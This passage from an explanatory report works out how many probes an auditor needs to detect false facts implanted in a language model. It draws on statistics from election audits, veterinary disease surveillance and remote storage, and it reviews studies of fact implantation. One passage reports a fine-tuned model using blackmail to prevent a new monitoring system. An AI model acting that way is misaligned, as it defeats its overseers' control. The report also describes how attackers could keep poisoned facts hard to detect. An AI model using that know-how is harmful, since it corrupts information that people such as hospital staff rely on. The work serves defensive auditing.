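It is unclear how much of this applies to false facts. Feng and Stiller's models had learned to withhold the secrets, so most prompts failed to bring them out. A model with an implanted false fact normally has no reason to withhold it and may state it whenever someone asks. The 4,096 prompts were also all meant to extract one secret, whereas the questions in a catalogue of 10,000 facts cover 10,000 different things. The experiment is good evidence that rare failures can be much rarer than their average suggests, but it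 gives no estimate of the sensitivity s of a question about an implanted fact.

### Why a leak is easier to prove than its absence

Anyone who finds a leaking prompt can prove that it leaks by running it again. Proving that no prompt leaks is much harder, because the proof has to cover every prompt. If an auditor can only ask the model questions, being certain that nothing on a finite list leaks requires checking every entry.

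Checking every possible prompt up to a given length quickly becomes impossible as the length increases, because the number of prompts grows exponentially. Feng and Stiller prove that even for an auditor who can read the model's full description, certifying the absence of leaks is co-NP-complete in general. This holds even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A counterexample is quick to check, but there is no general way to write a short, quickly checkable proof that none exists unless NP and co-NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

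The proof builds a model that leaks exactly when the prompt solves a given logical puzzle. Certifying that this model never leaks amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution, which is a standard hard problem. Such a model is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular real model is hard to certify. Feng and Stiller also identify simplified kinds of attention model for which certification is fast. The theorem also matters little for a catalogue of 10,000 facts, because an auditor can ask all 10,000 questions.

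### Has anyone tested this on implanted false facts?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how the chance of detecting implanted false facts rises with the number of probes. The nearest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked them to identify it. A single question seldom worked well. It worked better to have a second language model, which didn't know the subject of the false information, question the first over four turns. Asking about "surprising beliefs" was also effective, but only because the synthetic training documents used words like "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do. An attacker could easily remove that clue. Unlike an auditor, the researchers also knew that there was something to find.

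Researchers have measured query budgets for a related problem that Fang and colleagues also studied, detecting when a host secretly substitutes one model for another. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), 250 requests were enough for a correct verdict in over 99.5% of audits, for each of four claimed models. That is less than a tenth of the 2,588 probes in the running example, because substituting a model changes many more answers than implanting a few facts. A closer comparison is a service that diverts only a fraction ε of its requests to a substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that the number of queries needed then grows as 1/ε if the substitute's answers are easy to recognise, as in the rule of three, and as 1/ε² if they are not. Even so, an auditor of such a service can repeat one good question until a request goes to the substitute, whereas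 repeating a question about one fact won't reveal that a different fact was implanted.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would implant ten false facts in a model, draw questions from a catalogue that covers those facts, and record how many questions it takes to expose one. The experiment is needed to test the sampling formula's assumptions rather than the formula itself, especially the assumptions that a question about an implanted fact always exposes it and that each implanted fact changes only one answer.

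### What a clean audit report can say

A truthful report should not call the model clean, or 95% likely to be clean. It should give the catalogue, the way the auditors drew the questions, the conditions of the test and the number of implanted facts that the audit was designed to catch. For the running example, it could say:

The auditors drew 2,588 different questions uniformly at random from a fixed catalogue of 10,000. They asked the model each one once, in the configuration that the hospital uses, and found no implanted false facts. If a question about an implanted fact always exposes it, a model with ten or more such facts in the catalogue would pass this audit less than 5% of the time.

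## What if a wrong answer may be an ordinary mistake?

The budget of 2,588 probes assumes that a question about an implanted fact always exposes it, and that a sound fact never looks corrupted. Real probes sometimes miss an implanted fact, because the model may give the true answer under some wordings, or the grader may overlook a falsehood in a reply that also contains the truth. They also sometimes flag a sound fact, because the model may be wrong about something nobody tampered with, or the answer key may be wrong.

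### Imperfect tests in animal health

Vets who certify that a herd or a country is free of a disease have the same two problems. A test's sensitivity corresponds to s, and its specificity, the chance that a healthy animal tests negative, corresponds to 1 − f. Cameron and Baldock (1998) objected in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both.

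Sensitivity is easy to add to the earlier formula. The sample includes any given implanted fact with probability n/N, and the probe then reveals it with probability s, so the audit catches it with probability s × n/N. The chance of missing all k is therefore about

(1 − s × n/N)^k

Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

n ≈ (N/s) × (1 − β^(1/k))

Ausvet lists the same formula for herds, and its online calculator, *Sample size for demonstration of freedom (detection of disease)*, cites a 1988 paper by MacDiarmid for the approximation. The formula divides the earlier number of probes by s. Nobody appears to have measured s for implanted facts, but with an illustrative value of 0.6, the running example needs 4,315 probes instead of 2,588.

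For small k, the formula can give a sample size larger than the catalogue. An auditor who asks one question about every fact misses all k implants with probability (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.6, that probability is 40% for one implanted fact and 6.4% for three, so one pass through the catalogue can reach 95% confidence only if at least four facts were implanted.

### False alarms outnumber the hits

The 4,315 probes cover 4.3 implanted facts on average and reveal 2.6 of them. If one sound fact in a hundred looks corrupted (f = 0.01), the probes also produce 43 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 18 is real.

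The rule that a single hit fails the model no longer works, because clean models would fail too. To give a clean model a 95% chance of passing all 4,315 probes, f would have to be about one in 84,000.

One answer is to tolerate some positive results. Cameron and Baldock's method, described in Stevenson's *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (2021), sets a cut-point for the number of positive tests. If the count is no higher than that, the vet can be confident that the disease is rarer than a stated level. Green has since published an algorithm that calculates these sample sizes exactly. The approach suits diseases that are fairly common compared with the test's errors. In a worked example from *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a survey of 500 people for tapeworm infection can have up to 14 positives and still meet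 a target of 1% prevalence.

Implanted facts are too rare to detect reliably by counting alarms. A clean model produces 43 alarms on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5, and a model with ten implanted facts produces 46. If the auditor sets the cut-point so that no more than 5% of clean models fail, only about 10% of the corrupted ones fail. The auditor also needs to know f very precisely. The tapeworm paper warns that a wrong estimate of specificity can lead to a wrong verdict in either direction. An error of 0.1 percentage points in f would shift the expected number of alarms by more than four, which is more than the implanted facts add.

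### Why the total number of errors reveals nothing

Without a reference model, the auditor has only the answer key, and every wrong answer is an alarm. Suppose that the model naturally gets 20% of the catalogue wrong. Ten implanted facts raise this to 20.1% at most. The number of independent questions needed to detect a shift δ in an error rate p is approximately

(z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here z₁ = 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of failing a clean model, and z₂ = 1.282 to a 90% chance of catching a corrupted one. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the auditor needs about 1.4 million questions, but the catalogue contains only 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the natural error rate exactly. Asking every question in the catalogue would remove the sampling error and show 2,010 wrong answers, but the auditor would not know that a clean model would have given 2,000.

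Because of the δ² in the formula, small numbers of implants take especially many probes to detect. Halving k quadruples the number of probes if the auditor can only count errors, but roughly doubles it if the auditor can recognise an implanted fact on sight.

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that "better models are harder to audit", but this is a different difficulty from the one discussed here because it concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Wang proves that the error of the best possible estimate of miscalibration shrinks only as the cube root of L × e/m, where e is the model's overall error rate, m is the number of questions with known answers, and L limits how sharply miscalibration can vary with confidence. When m × e is below about 1, nobody can detect a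 miscalibration as large as the error rate itself.

That threshold is not the number of questions needed to find implanted facts. A model with a 20% error rate reaches it after only five questions. The slogan doesn't apply to implanted facts either. Models become harder to audit in Wang's sense because the required precision tightens as the error rate falls. An auditor looking for ten implanted facts always has to detect the same difference of 0.1 percentage points, and natural errors make it harder to detect. If the natural error rate is 5% instead of 20%, the number of questions needed falls from 1.4 million to about 410,000.

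Wang also quotes the usual rule for accuracy, which treats differences smaller than two standard errors as noise. For the 14,042 questions of MMLU and an error rate of 16%, two standard errors is 0.6 percentage points. The equivalent for calibration is 2.8 points. Both are much larger than the 0.1-point difference considered here.

### Asking again

As long as some facts in the catalogue are untested, it is better to use a probe on one of them than to ask about an old one again. Asking about each fact twice raises the chance of detecting an implanted one from 0.6 to 0.84, if the two attempts are independent. The audit then needs to cover only 3,082 facts, but that takes 6,164 probes, compared with 4,315 for asking about more facts once each.

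Repeating probes becomes worthwhile when the auditor runs out of new facts to probe. Detecting a single implanted fact with s = 0.6 at 95% confidence takes about 33,600 probes, or three full passes through the catalogue and part of a fourth.

Both calculations are optimistic because the attempts are rarely independent. A model that always picks its most likely next token will usually repeat its answer word for word, so the auditor has to change the wording, and even then the answers will be related. Survey statisticians account for related observations by dividing their number by a "design effect". Stevenson gives this as 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of observations in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. Stevenson's example is a survey of stove use in villages, with 75 households per village and a ρ of 0.2. The 75 households carry about as much information as five unrelated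 ones. As a rough guide, five rewordings of a question with ρ = 0.5 carry as much information as 1.7 independent questions.

Asking again can also weed out false alarms caused by random slips or an unlucky choice of words. It won't remove a natural error that the model has thoroughly learned. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date however the auditor asks.

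### Confirming each alarm

Vets mostly avoid false alarms by running further tests on every positive result and counting it only if those tests confirm it. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that this is why surveys usually treat specificity as perfect.

APHIS, the animal-health service of the US Department of Agriculture, points out that a testing protocol with near-perfect specificity has lower sensitivity, because the follow-up tests will clear some infected animals. The auditor must therefore calculate the sample size from the sensitivity of the whole protocol. Suppose that the auditor follows up each alarm with ten further questions, and that this confirms 90% of the real ones. The overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the first stage grows from 4,315 probes to 4,794. That stage produces about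 51 alarms, so the follow-up adds roughly 510 questions. This is a modest amount of extra testing to remove most of the false alarms, if the follow-up can distinguish them from real ones.

Meletis and colleagues say that the assumption of perfect specificity, meaning no false positives, may fail where a disease is endemic or where no one does confirmatory tests. Natural errors are also common in language models. An auditor can confirm that an answer is wrong by asking more questions or checking reference works, but wants to know whether someone implanted the error.

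Confirmation can remove real findings as well as false ones. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested JANUS, a procedure that looks for types of question on which a model does unusually badly. It selects candidates on one half of the data and keeps those it can confirm on the other half. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real pattern, the confirmation step cut the share of audits with a false finding from 23.0% to 8.5% in the worst of three set-ups. But with samples of 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a real 10-point difference in fewer than 4% of simulations. If ten implanted facts were all about one drug, an auditor who hoped to find them through that pattern would need a much larger sample.

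### A blinded audit with planted flaws

The clearest recent evidence on false alarms comes from medical prediction models, which are much simpler than language models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on the records of a large stroke trial. Some predicted death within six months, and others predicted either death or dependency in that time. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model. One copy understated the risk for a group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could only invent patients and see what each model predicted for them.

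GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 flaws. It missed only the smallest of the reversed effects. A program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it.

The false alarms were much worse. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. It listed an average of 17.3 problems for clean models, compared with 10.0 for flawed ones. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check against the models, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something that was present but too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find at all.

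Checking only the first problem on each list would have worked quite well. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models. In the runs on clean models, the first problem passed the check six times, and all six were irregularities that nobody had planted.

This is good evidence that an AI auditor with high sensitivity can have a very high false-alarm rate, and that a mechanical check removes many of the false alarms. It is weak evidence about finding implanted facts, because the flaws were large and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the three kinds of problem to report. The groups with understated risk contained 6% to 13% of the patients, whereas ten implanted facts affect 0.1% of the catalogue.

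### Comparing each answer with a reference model

If the auditor has a trusted earlier version of the model, an alarm can mean that the two versions disagree. Natural errors that both versions share then cancel out. If the earlier model also has the wrong date for the battle, there is no disagreement and no alarm. False alarms now come from answers that changed for innocent reasons, and their number depends on how much legitimate training took place between the two versions:

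| What raises an alarm | False-alarm rate (f) | False alarms in 4,315 probes | True hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, with 20% natural errors | 20% | 862 | 2.6 |
| Disagreement, after retraining that changed 4% of answers | 4% | 172 | 2.6 |
| Disagreement, after retraining that changed 1% | 1% | 43 | 2.6 |
| Disagreement, after retraining that changed 0.1% | 0.1% | 4 | 2.6 |
| Disagreement, with no other changes | 0% | 0 | 2.6 |

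The last row describes an attacker who downloads an open model, edits ten facts and uploads it again. An auditor who has the original can treat every disagreement between the two versions as a hit if both run under the same conditions. The 4% row is realistic for a fine-tuned model. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on true statements about capitals, its MMLU score fell by about four percentage points, so at least that share of its answers must have gone from right to wrong.

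Disagreements give the auditor a useful list of facts to examine, but counting them is still not enough. Suppose that honest retraining changed 1% of the answers, half for the better and half for the worse. Ten implanted facts would make changes for the worse slightly more common. To detect that difference with the same error rates as before, the auditor would need about 90,000 questions, which is far fewer than 1.4 million but still nine times the size of the catalogue.

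The comparison also cancels falsehoods that both versions share. If an attacker poisoned web pages before the developer trained the earlier version, both versions may have learned the same false fact, and they will agree on it. The reference model has to predate the attack, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows whether an attack took place. (Testing whether a model has changed at all is a different and easier task.)

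### Showing that some facts are corrupted without saying which

So far, each probe has either raised an alarm or not. An auditor who can see output probabilities can also measure, for example, how far the model's preference for the true answer has dropped since the earlier version. The auditor can't tell from a moderate drop whether any one fact was altered, but can detect that something is wrong with the model if there are more moderate drops than expected.

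Higher criticism, a statistical method that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin analysed in 2004, tests for such an excess. The auditor turns each fact's drop into a p-value, the probability that a sound fact would show a drop at least that large. If every fact is sound, about 100 of 10,000 p-values should be below 0.01, and about one should be below 0.0001. If eight are below 0.0001, that is seven standard deviations more than expected, so some of those eight facts are almost certainly corrupted. But about one of them is probably there by chance, and the auditor can't tell which from the p-values alone.

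Since nobody knows the best cut-off in advance, higher criticism tries them all. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, calls the i-th one p₍ᵢ₎, and takes the largest value of

√N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

usually over the smaller half of the list. Each value is the excess of small p-values at one cut-off, measured in standard deviations.

Donoho and Jin worked out how strong the individual signals must be for this to succeed, assuming normally distributed scores and a very large N. With k equal to the fourth root of N, as in the running example, detection becomes possible when each implanted fact shifts its score by √(0.5 ln N), or 2.1 standard deviations. Picking out most of the implanted facts takes a shift of √(1.5 ln N), or 3.7 standard deviations. Between these two thresholds, the auditor can know that the model is corrupted but can't list the corrupted facts.

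A catalogue of 10,000 is too small for these limits to be accurate. The simplest alternative test uses only the smallest p-value and fails the model if it is below about 0.000005, a threshold that fails a clean model 5% of the time. For this test to detect a model with ten implanted facts with 95% probability, each fact must shift its score by 3.8 standard deviations. The test would then single out two or three of the ten on average. In theory, higher criticism has a clear advantage over this test only when k is larger than the fourth root of N, which is 10 for this catalogue. With ten implanted facts or fewer, most of the benefit comes from using graded scores.

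With right-or-wrong grading there is almost no benefit. If f = 0.01 and the auditor probes the entire catalogue, the expected number of alarms is 100 for a clean model and 106 for a corrupted one, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Higher criticism also depends on accurate p-values far out in the tail. To recognize a one-in-10,000 drop, the auditor needs tens of thousands of examples of how honest retraining changes answers. If the retraining in those examples changes answers less than the clean model's own retraining did, the clean model will look corrupted.

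### Asking is cheap and checking is not

The number of probes matters less than it used to, because questions have become cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The cost of 4,315 questions at those prices would fall from about $1,300 to $1.73. An auditor still has to pay whatever the model under test costs to run, and can't switch to the cheapest model.

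Establishing the truth is far more expensive. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write misleading news articles and then had an AI agent with web search check them. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest. Nearly two-thirds of the checking cost was search fees, which may not fall as fast as the price of AI. The agent could search only public sources, so it couldn't settle claims that required an expert or restricted data.

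Huang and colleagues measured the cost of checking whole articles, which contain several claims. A single fact should cost less to check, but their price gives a useful order of magnitude. Checking 4,315 facts would cost about $770, some 450 times as much as asking the questions. An answer key for the entire catalogue would cost about $1,800, though the auditor could reuse it for other models.

A reference model makes most of this checking unnecessary. The auditor can ask both versions the 4,315 questions for about $3.50 and check only the answers that differ. If legitimate retraining changed 1% of the answers, the auditor would have about 46 to check, which would cost roughly $8. With an answer key but no reference model, the auditor would have about 860 wrong answers and no cheap way to tell which were implanted.

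## How many questions does one implanted fact affect?

An implanted fact can change the answers to several questions, although every budget so far assumes that it changes exactly one. A model that gives the wrong maximum dose for a drug may also give the wrong number of tablets per day and the wrong threshold for an overdose. An implanted fact's footprint is the set of questions whose answers it changes, and the auditor can catch the falsehood by asking any one of them.

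The formula from election audits still works if the auditor replaces k with K, the total number of catalogue answers that the implanted facts change. If each of the ten facts in the running example changes ten different answers, K is 100, and the auditor needs 294 probes instead of 2,588. Other footprints give these budgets, for a 95% chance of detection with perfect probes:

| Catalogue answers changed by each fact | Probes for ten implanted facts | Probes for one implanted fact |
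|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,588 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 1,390 | 7,764 |
| 5 | 581 | 4,507 |
| 10 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100 | 29 | 294 |

The number of probes needed depends on the total number of changed answers, not on how they are divided among the facts. If one fact changes 91 answers and the other nine change one each, the auditor still needs 294 probes, though the hits will nearly always come from the first fact.

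An auditor can't get this reduction by adding more questions about each fact to the catalogue. With ten related questions for each of the 10,000 facts, the implanted facts affect 100 answers out of 100,000, and the auditor needs 2,950 probes, slightly more than before. A larger footprint helps only if individual questions depend on several facts. If a catalogue has as many questions as facts, the average footprint equals the average number of facts that a question depends on, because both are the total number of links between facts and questions divided by the same number. The average footprint is therefore ten only if questions depend on ten facts on average, and a question like "What is the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen?" depends on one or two.

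### How far a false fact spreads

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models apply implanted facts beyond direct questions about them. They used 24 falsehoods, in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | A revolt against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | 5 |
| Events before it ends | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 | 5 |
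| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | 5 |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 |

The three methods used to implant each fact in Llama 3.3 70B were prompting, locate-and-edit and synthetic document fine-tuning. Prompting placed the falsehood in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The locate-and-edit method was AlphaEdit, applied to each false story as a series of single-sentence changes.

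Three tests measured how far an implanted fact spread. One of the egregious falsehoods, for example, was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For a downstream task, the model had to write code for a smart oven. For a question about causal implications, which didn't mention the false fact, it had to give the temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery. For a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few assumptions, it had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the fact, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

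The prompted and fine-tuned models used the false facts in all three tests, and in the downstream tasks they used them at high rates for every class except the egregious one. The models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them. For fine-tuning, the original model's probability for the false answer explained nearly 60% of the variance between facts on most measures.

Some implanted facts affected answers to distantly related questions. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find exoplanets. Fine-tuning also implanted the falsehoods as firmly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, the only language of the training documents. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news article, describes a similar result with a false claim about the singer Ed Sheeran's sprinting. The training documents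 included warnings that the claim was untrue, but the models still predicted that Sheeran would beat someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds "by a massive margin".

These tests show that an implanted fact can affect answers to relevant questions, but they don't measure how many questions it affects, because the researchers knew each falsehood and wrote questions to bring it out. In a general catalogue, most questions have nothing to do with an implanted fact about cakes, for example.

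Distant consequences are also hard to grade. One of the subtle falsehoods was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Slocum and colleagues asked for the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The fine-tuned model cited the invented research as a source of demand and estimated $66 million. The edited model did not mention the research and estimated $23.4 million. But the prompted model mentioned the false theory and still estimated $23 million, so the total doesn't show whether the theory was part of a model's reasoning. An auditor would have to read the reasoning and recognise the theory as false.

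Sensitivity therefore probably falls with distance from the implanted fact. Suppose a probe reveals the corruption with probability 0.6 when it asks about the fact itself, but only 0.2 when it asks about one of its nine consequences. With ten implanted facts, the auditor would need about 1,225 probes. With a sensitivity of 0.6 for every affected question, the auditor would need 4,315 probes if each fact affected one question and 492 if each affected ten.

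The attacker also has some control over the footprint. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of different prompts used to generate the 40,000 training documents, down to paraphrases of a single description. The less varied documents changed answers to direct questions about as much, but changed answers to indirect questions much less. An attacker who only wants the model to give one wrong dose could therefore keep the footprint small by training on paraphrases. Planning for 294 probes assumes that the attacker wanted a broad effect or didn't try to limit it.

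### Telling the model to doubt itself

Slocum and colleagues tried several ways an auditor might expose a false fact by asking the model to reconsider it. They told models that someone had just trained them on something false, and told them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the error in a text that contained the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns.

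The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it unless it was egregious. When told to doubt itself, a model fine-tuned on the Kansas falsehood repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that voters had defeated it. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted the falsehood, fine-tuned models often explained the conflict away. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

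Belief in the implanted fact did fall substantially when Slocum and colleagues gave the model a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the original model. A model may change its answer in this test just because it follows search results, so the test can't distinguish an implanted fact from a genuine one.

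This persistence helps an auditor who has an answer key. If a falsehood survives rewording, translation and argument, a single direct question will probably reveal it, so s should be high for plausible facts implanted by fine-tuning. An auditor without a key is worse off, because the model's answers hold up under challenge much as they would for a true fact.

### Effects on unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also make a model bring up the implanted fact when nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues measured this with three kinds of questions, which varied in how closely they related to the fact. For a falsehood about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, they first asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, then what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Finally, they asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical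 salesperson. This request was unrelated to the drug but included words that might trigger a mention of it, such as "committee" and "voting". Models trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned the drug or the vote on it far more often than the original model did, sometimes even in the career advice.

Adding web pages and markers to the training documents, as Slocum and colleagues normally do, reduced these mentions but left them somewhat more common than in the original model. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also cut them sharply, but weakened the implanted belief. The researchers counted every mention of the topic, true or false, so a mention is not necessarily a wrong answer. It is a clue about where to look, which an auditor will miss by asking only for one-word answers.

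Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found much broader damage. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents asserting false claims and averaged the results over five claims. Belief in the claims rose from 9.8 to 92.8 out of 100, while the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use fell from 78.9 to 63.6. The model also became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, as the gap between its belief in the two shrank from 87.3 points to 67.4. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that true and false statements became harder to separate with activation classifiers.

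If 15% of catalogue answers changed in this way, an auditor with a reference model would have a 95% chance of seeing a difference within 19 random probes. Like a drop in benchmark scores, the difference would show only that someone had retrained the model.

A skilled attacker can also avoid most of these side effects. Nutter and colleagues trained the false claims into the raw model, before the stage that turns it into an assistant, and then added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. This method, which they call grafting, produced a belief score of 81.8, while the capability score stayed at 78.1 and the gap between real and made-up entities stayed at 80.5.

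An implanted fact can also affect answers that have no logical connection to it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model's responses reflected the new belief in direct questions, in related tasks and when challenged. The misaligned share of its responses also rose from almost zero to about 90% in a scenario where it could use blackmail to prevent a new monitoring system, though Jose and Stastny are not sure why.

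The belief also lacked an effect it should have had. When other models learn to reward hack during training, they can become misaligned more generally, and an instruction calling the hacking acceptable prevents this. The implanted belief did not prevent it, and the misalignment was worse than without the documents. This belief is a value judgement, not a checkable fact, so the result may not carry over to a belief about a drug dose. But it suggests that an auditor can't work out a footprint just by listing what follows from the falsehood.

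### Catching a shallow edit by its contradictions

An implanted fact that affects few questions is hard to detect by probing, but it leaves the model contradicting itself. Suppose an attacker edits a model to give 6 grams as the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen for adults. If the edit is shallow, the model may still answer that an adult can take at most eight 500-milligram tablets a day, which is 4 grams. Anyone can see that these answers conflict without knowing the correct dose.

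A consistency probe is a pair of questions like this, and it counts as two probes in the budget. The auditor needs only a rule connecting the answers, not an answer key. This could make an audit much cheaper, because establishing the truth costs hundreds of times as much as asking a question.

Suppose an auditor could sort the catalogue's questions into 5,000 pairs so that an error in either answer always produced a contradiction. Ten shallow edits would almost certainly fall in ten different pairs. For a 95% chance of including at least one edit, the auditor would need about 1,294 pairs, or 2,588 questions, the same number as before. If the second question in each pair had to come from outside the catalogue, the auditor would need twice as many questions.

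Results with AlphaEdit suggest that real edits do leave such contradictions. Slocum and colleagues found that AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a false story without the rest, and that making more edits per claim did not consistently improve the results. This was an unusually hard test, because their stories had many parts and AlphaEdit is designed for simple substitutions.

A deeply implanted fact is harder to detect through contradictions. If the attacker's documents give both the false dose and the matching number of tablets, the model's two answers agree, and the auditor learns nothing by comparing them. The auditor can find a contradiction only by pairing a question inside the footprint with one outside it. This might work for the egregious facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked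 to criticise a text that stated it. Models trained on the more plausible facts mostly did not identify them as false in that test.

The attacker therefore faces a trade-off. Spreading a falsehood to related questions removes the contradictions, but gives an auditor with an answer key more wrong answers to find. If the attacker leaves those questions alone, there are fewer wrong answers, but consistency probes can detect the edit. An auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect should divide the budget between direct questions and pairs of related questions.

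Models also contradict themselves without any tampering, and a contradiction doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. If 1% of the pairs unaffected by implanted facts are inconsistent, 1,294 pairs will produce about 13 false alarms and 2.6 real detections.

The trade-off also disappears for facts with few connections. For example, one falsehood Slocum and colleagues used was that the Jedek language died out in March 2022 with its last speaker. A model could hold this falsehood without getting much else wrong or contradicting much else it has learned.

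### The same problem in remote storage

Companies that pay others to store their data face a very similar problem. The provider may delete files that nobody opens so it can resell the space, or it may hide an accidental loss. The customer wants to check that the data is still there without downloading all of it. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposed checking by random sampling.

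The customer divides a file into blocks and computes a tag for each one, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The provider stores the blocks and the tags, and the customer keeps only the keys. To run a check, the customer names some blocks at random. The provider must combine those blocks and their tags into one short proof, which the customer can verify without having the blocks. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer paper by the same group, the request and the proof are each slightly over a kilobit.

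The group's example has the same numbers as the running example with a footprint of ten. If the provider has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, checking 460 random blocks has more than a 99% chance of detecting the corruption. The election-audit formula gives 448 blocks.

Like random probes, the scheme usually misses rare corruption. If the provider has corrupted a single block, 460 checks find it only 4.6% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues point out that even one changed bit can make an encrypted file useless.

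Their solution is to encode the file with an error-correcting code before uploading it. The code adds redundant blocks that let the customer rebuild missing ones. Suppose that any 9,000 of the 10,000 stored blocks are enough to recover the whole file. If the provider corrupts 1,000 blocks or fewer, the customer can repair the damage. To destroy anything, the provider must corrupt at least 1,001 blocks, and 29 random checks then have a 95% chance of detecting the corruption. With the practical codes that Ateniese and colleagues tested, the encoding improved the guarantee from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

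Juels and Kaliski proposed a related scheme in 2007, called proofs of retrievability, which also uses error-correcting codes. It aims to show that the customer can get the file back, not just that the provider still has most of it.

### Do related facts work like an error-correcting code?

Related facts provide some of the same redundancy. The tablet count, the overdose threshold and the dosing schedule all carry information about the maximum dose, so someone who knows them can often detect a wrong maximum and sometimes correct it. An attacker who wants to avoid contradictions must change all of these facts, just as a storage provider must corrupt many blocks to destroy one.

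In the storage scheme, minor damage is harmless because the customer repairs it by decoding. Users of a language model don't normally decode anything, so a nurse who asks for a maximum dose gets the false answer even if a dozen related answers are still correct. The attacker can therefore do harm with a falsehood that affects only one question, although the correct related answers help an auditor notice it.

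The links between facts are also uneven. The designer of a storage code can protect every block, but nobody designed these links, so an attacker can look for a fact that has very few. The links are also less exact than a cryptographic tag, which is practically impossible to forge. A wrong tablet count may be an arithmetic slip, and some apparent contradictions have innocent explanations.

An attacker can also change the related facts cheaply. Synthetic documents can mention the consequences of the falsehood along with the falsehood, and Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating 40,000 documents at about $80 per fact.

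A hospital could add the missing decoding step to its own software. Before acting on a dose, the software could also ask the model for the tablet count and the overdose threshold, and stop if the answers were inconsistent. This would require extra questions every time someone used the model, and it would catch only falsehoods that the attacker had not made consistent.

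## Can one probe test many facts at once?

Every probe so far has tested a single fact, or a question that depends on a few. A pooled probe is a single test whose outcome depends on many facts, so one good result could clear hundreds of them. Laboratories have pooled blood samples for decades, and an auditor can use the same mathematics to calculate how few tests would be needed if facts in a language model could be pooled too.

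### Dorfman's pooled blood tests

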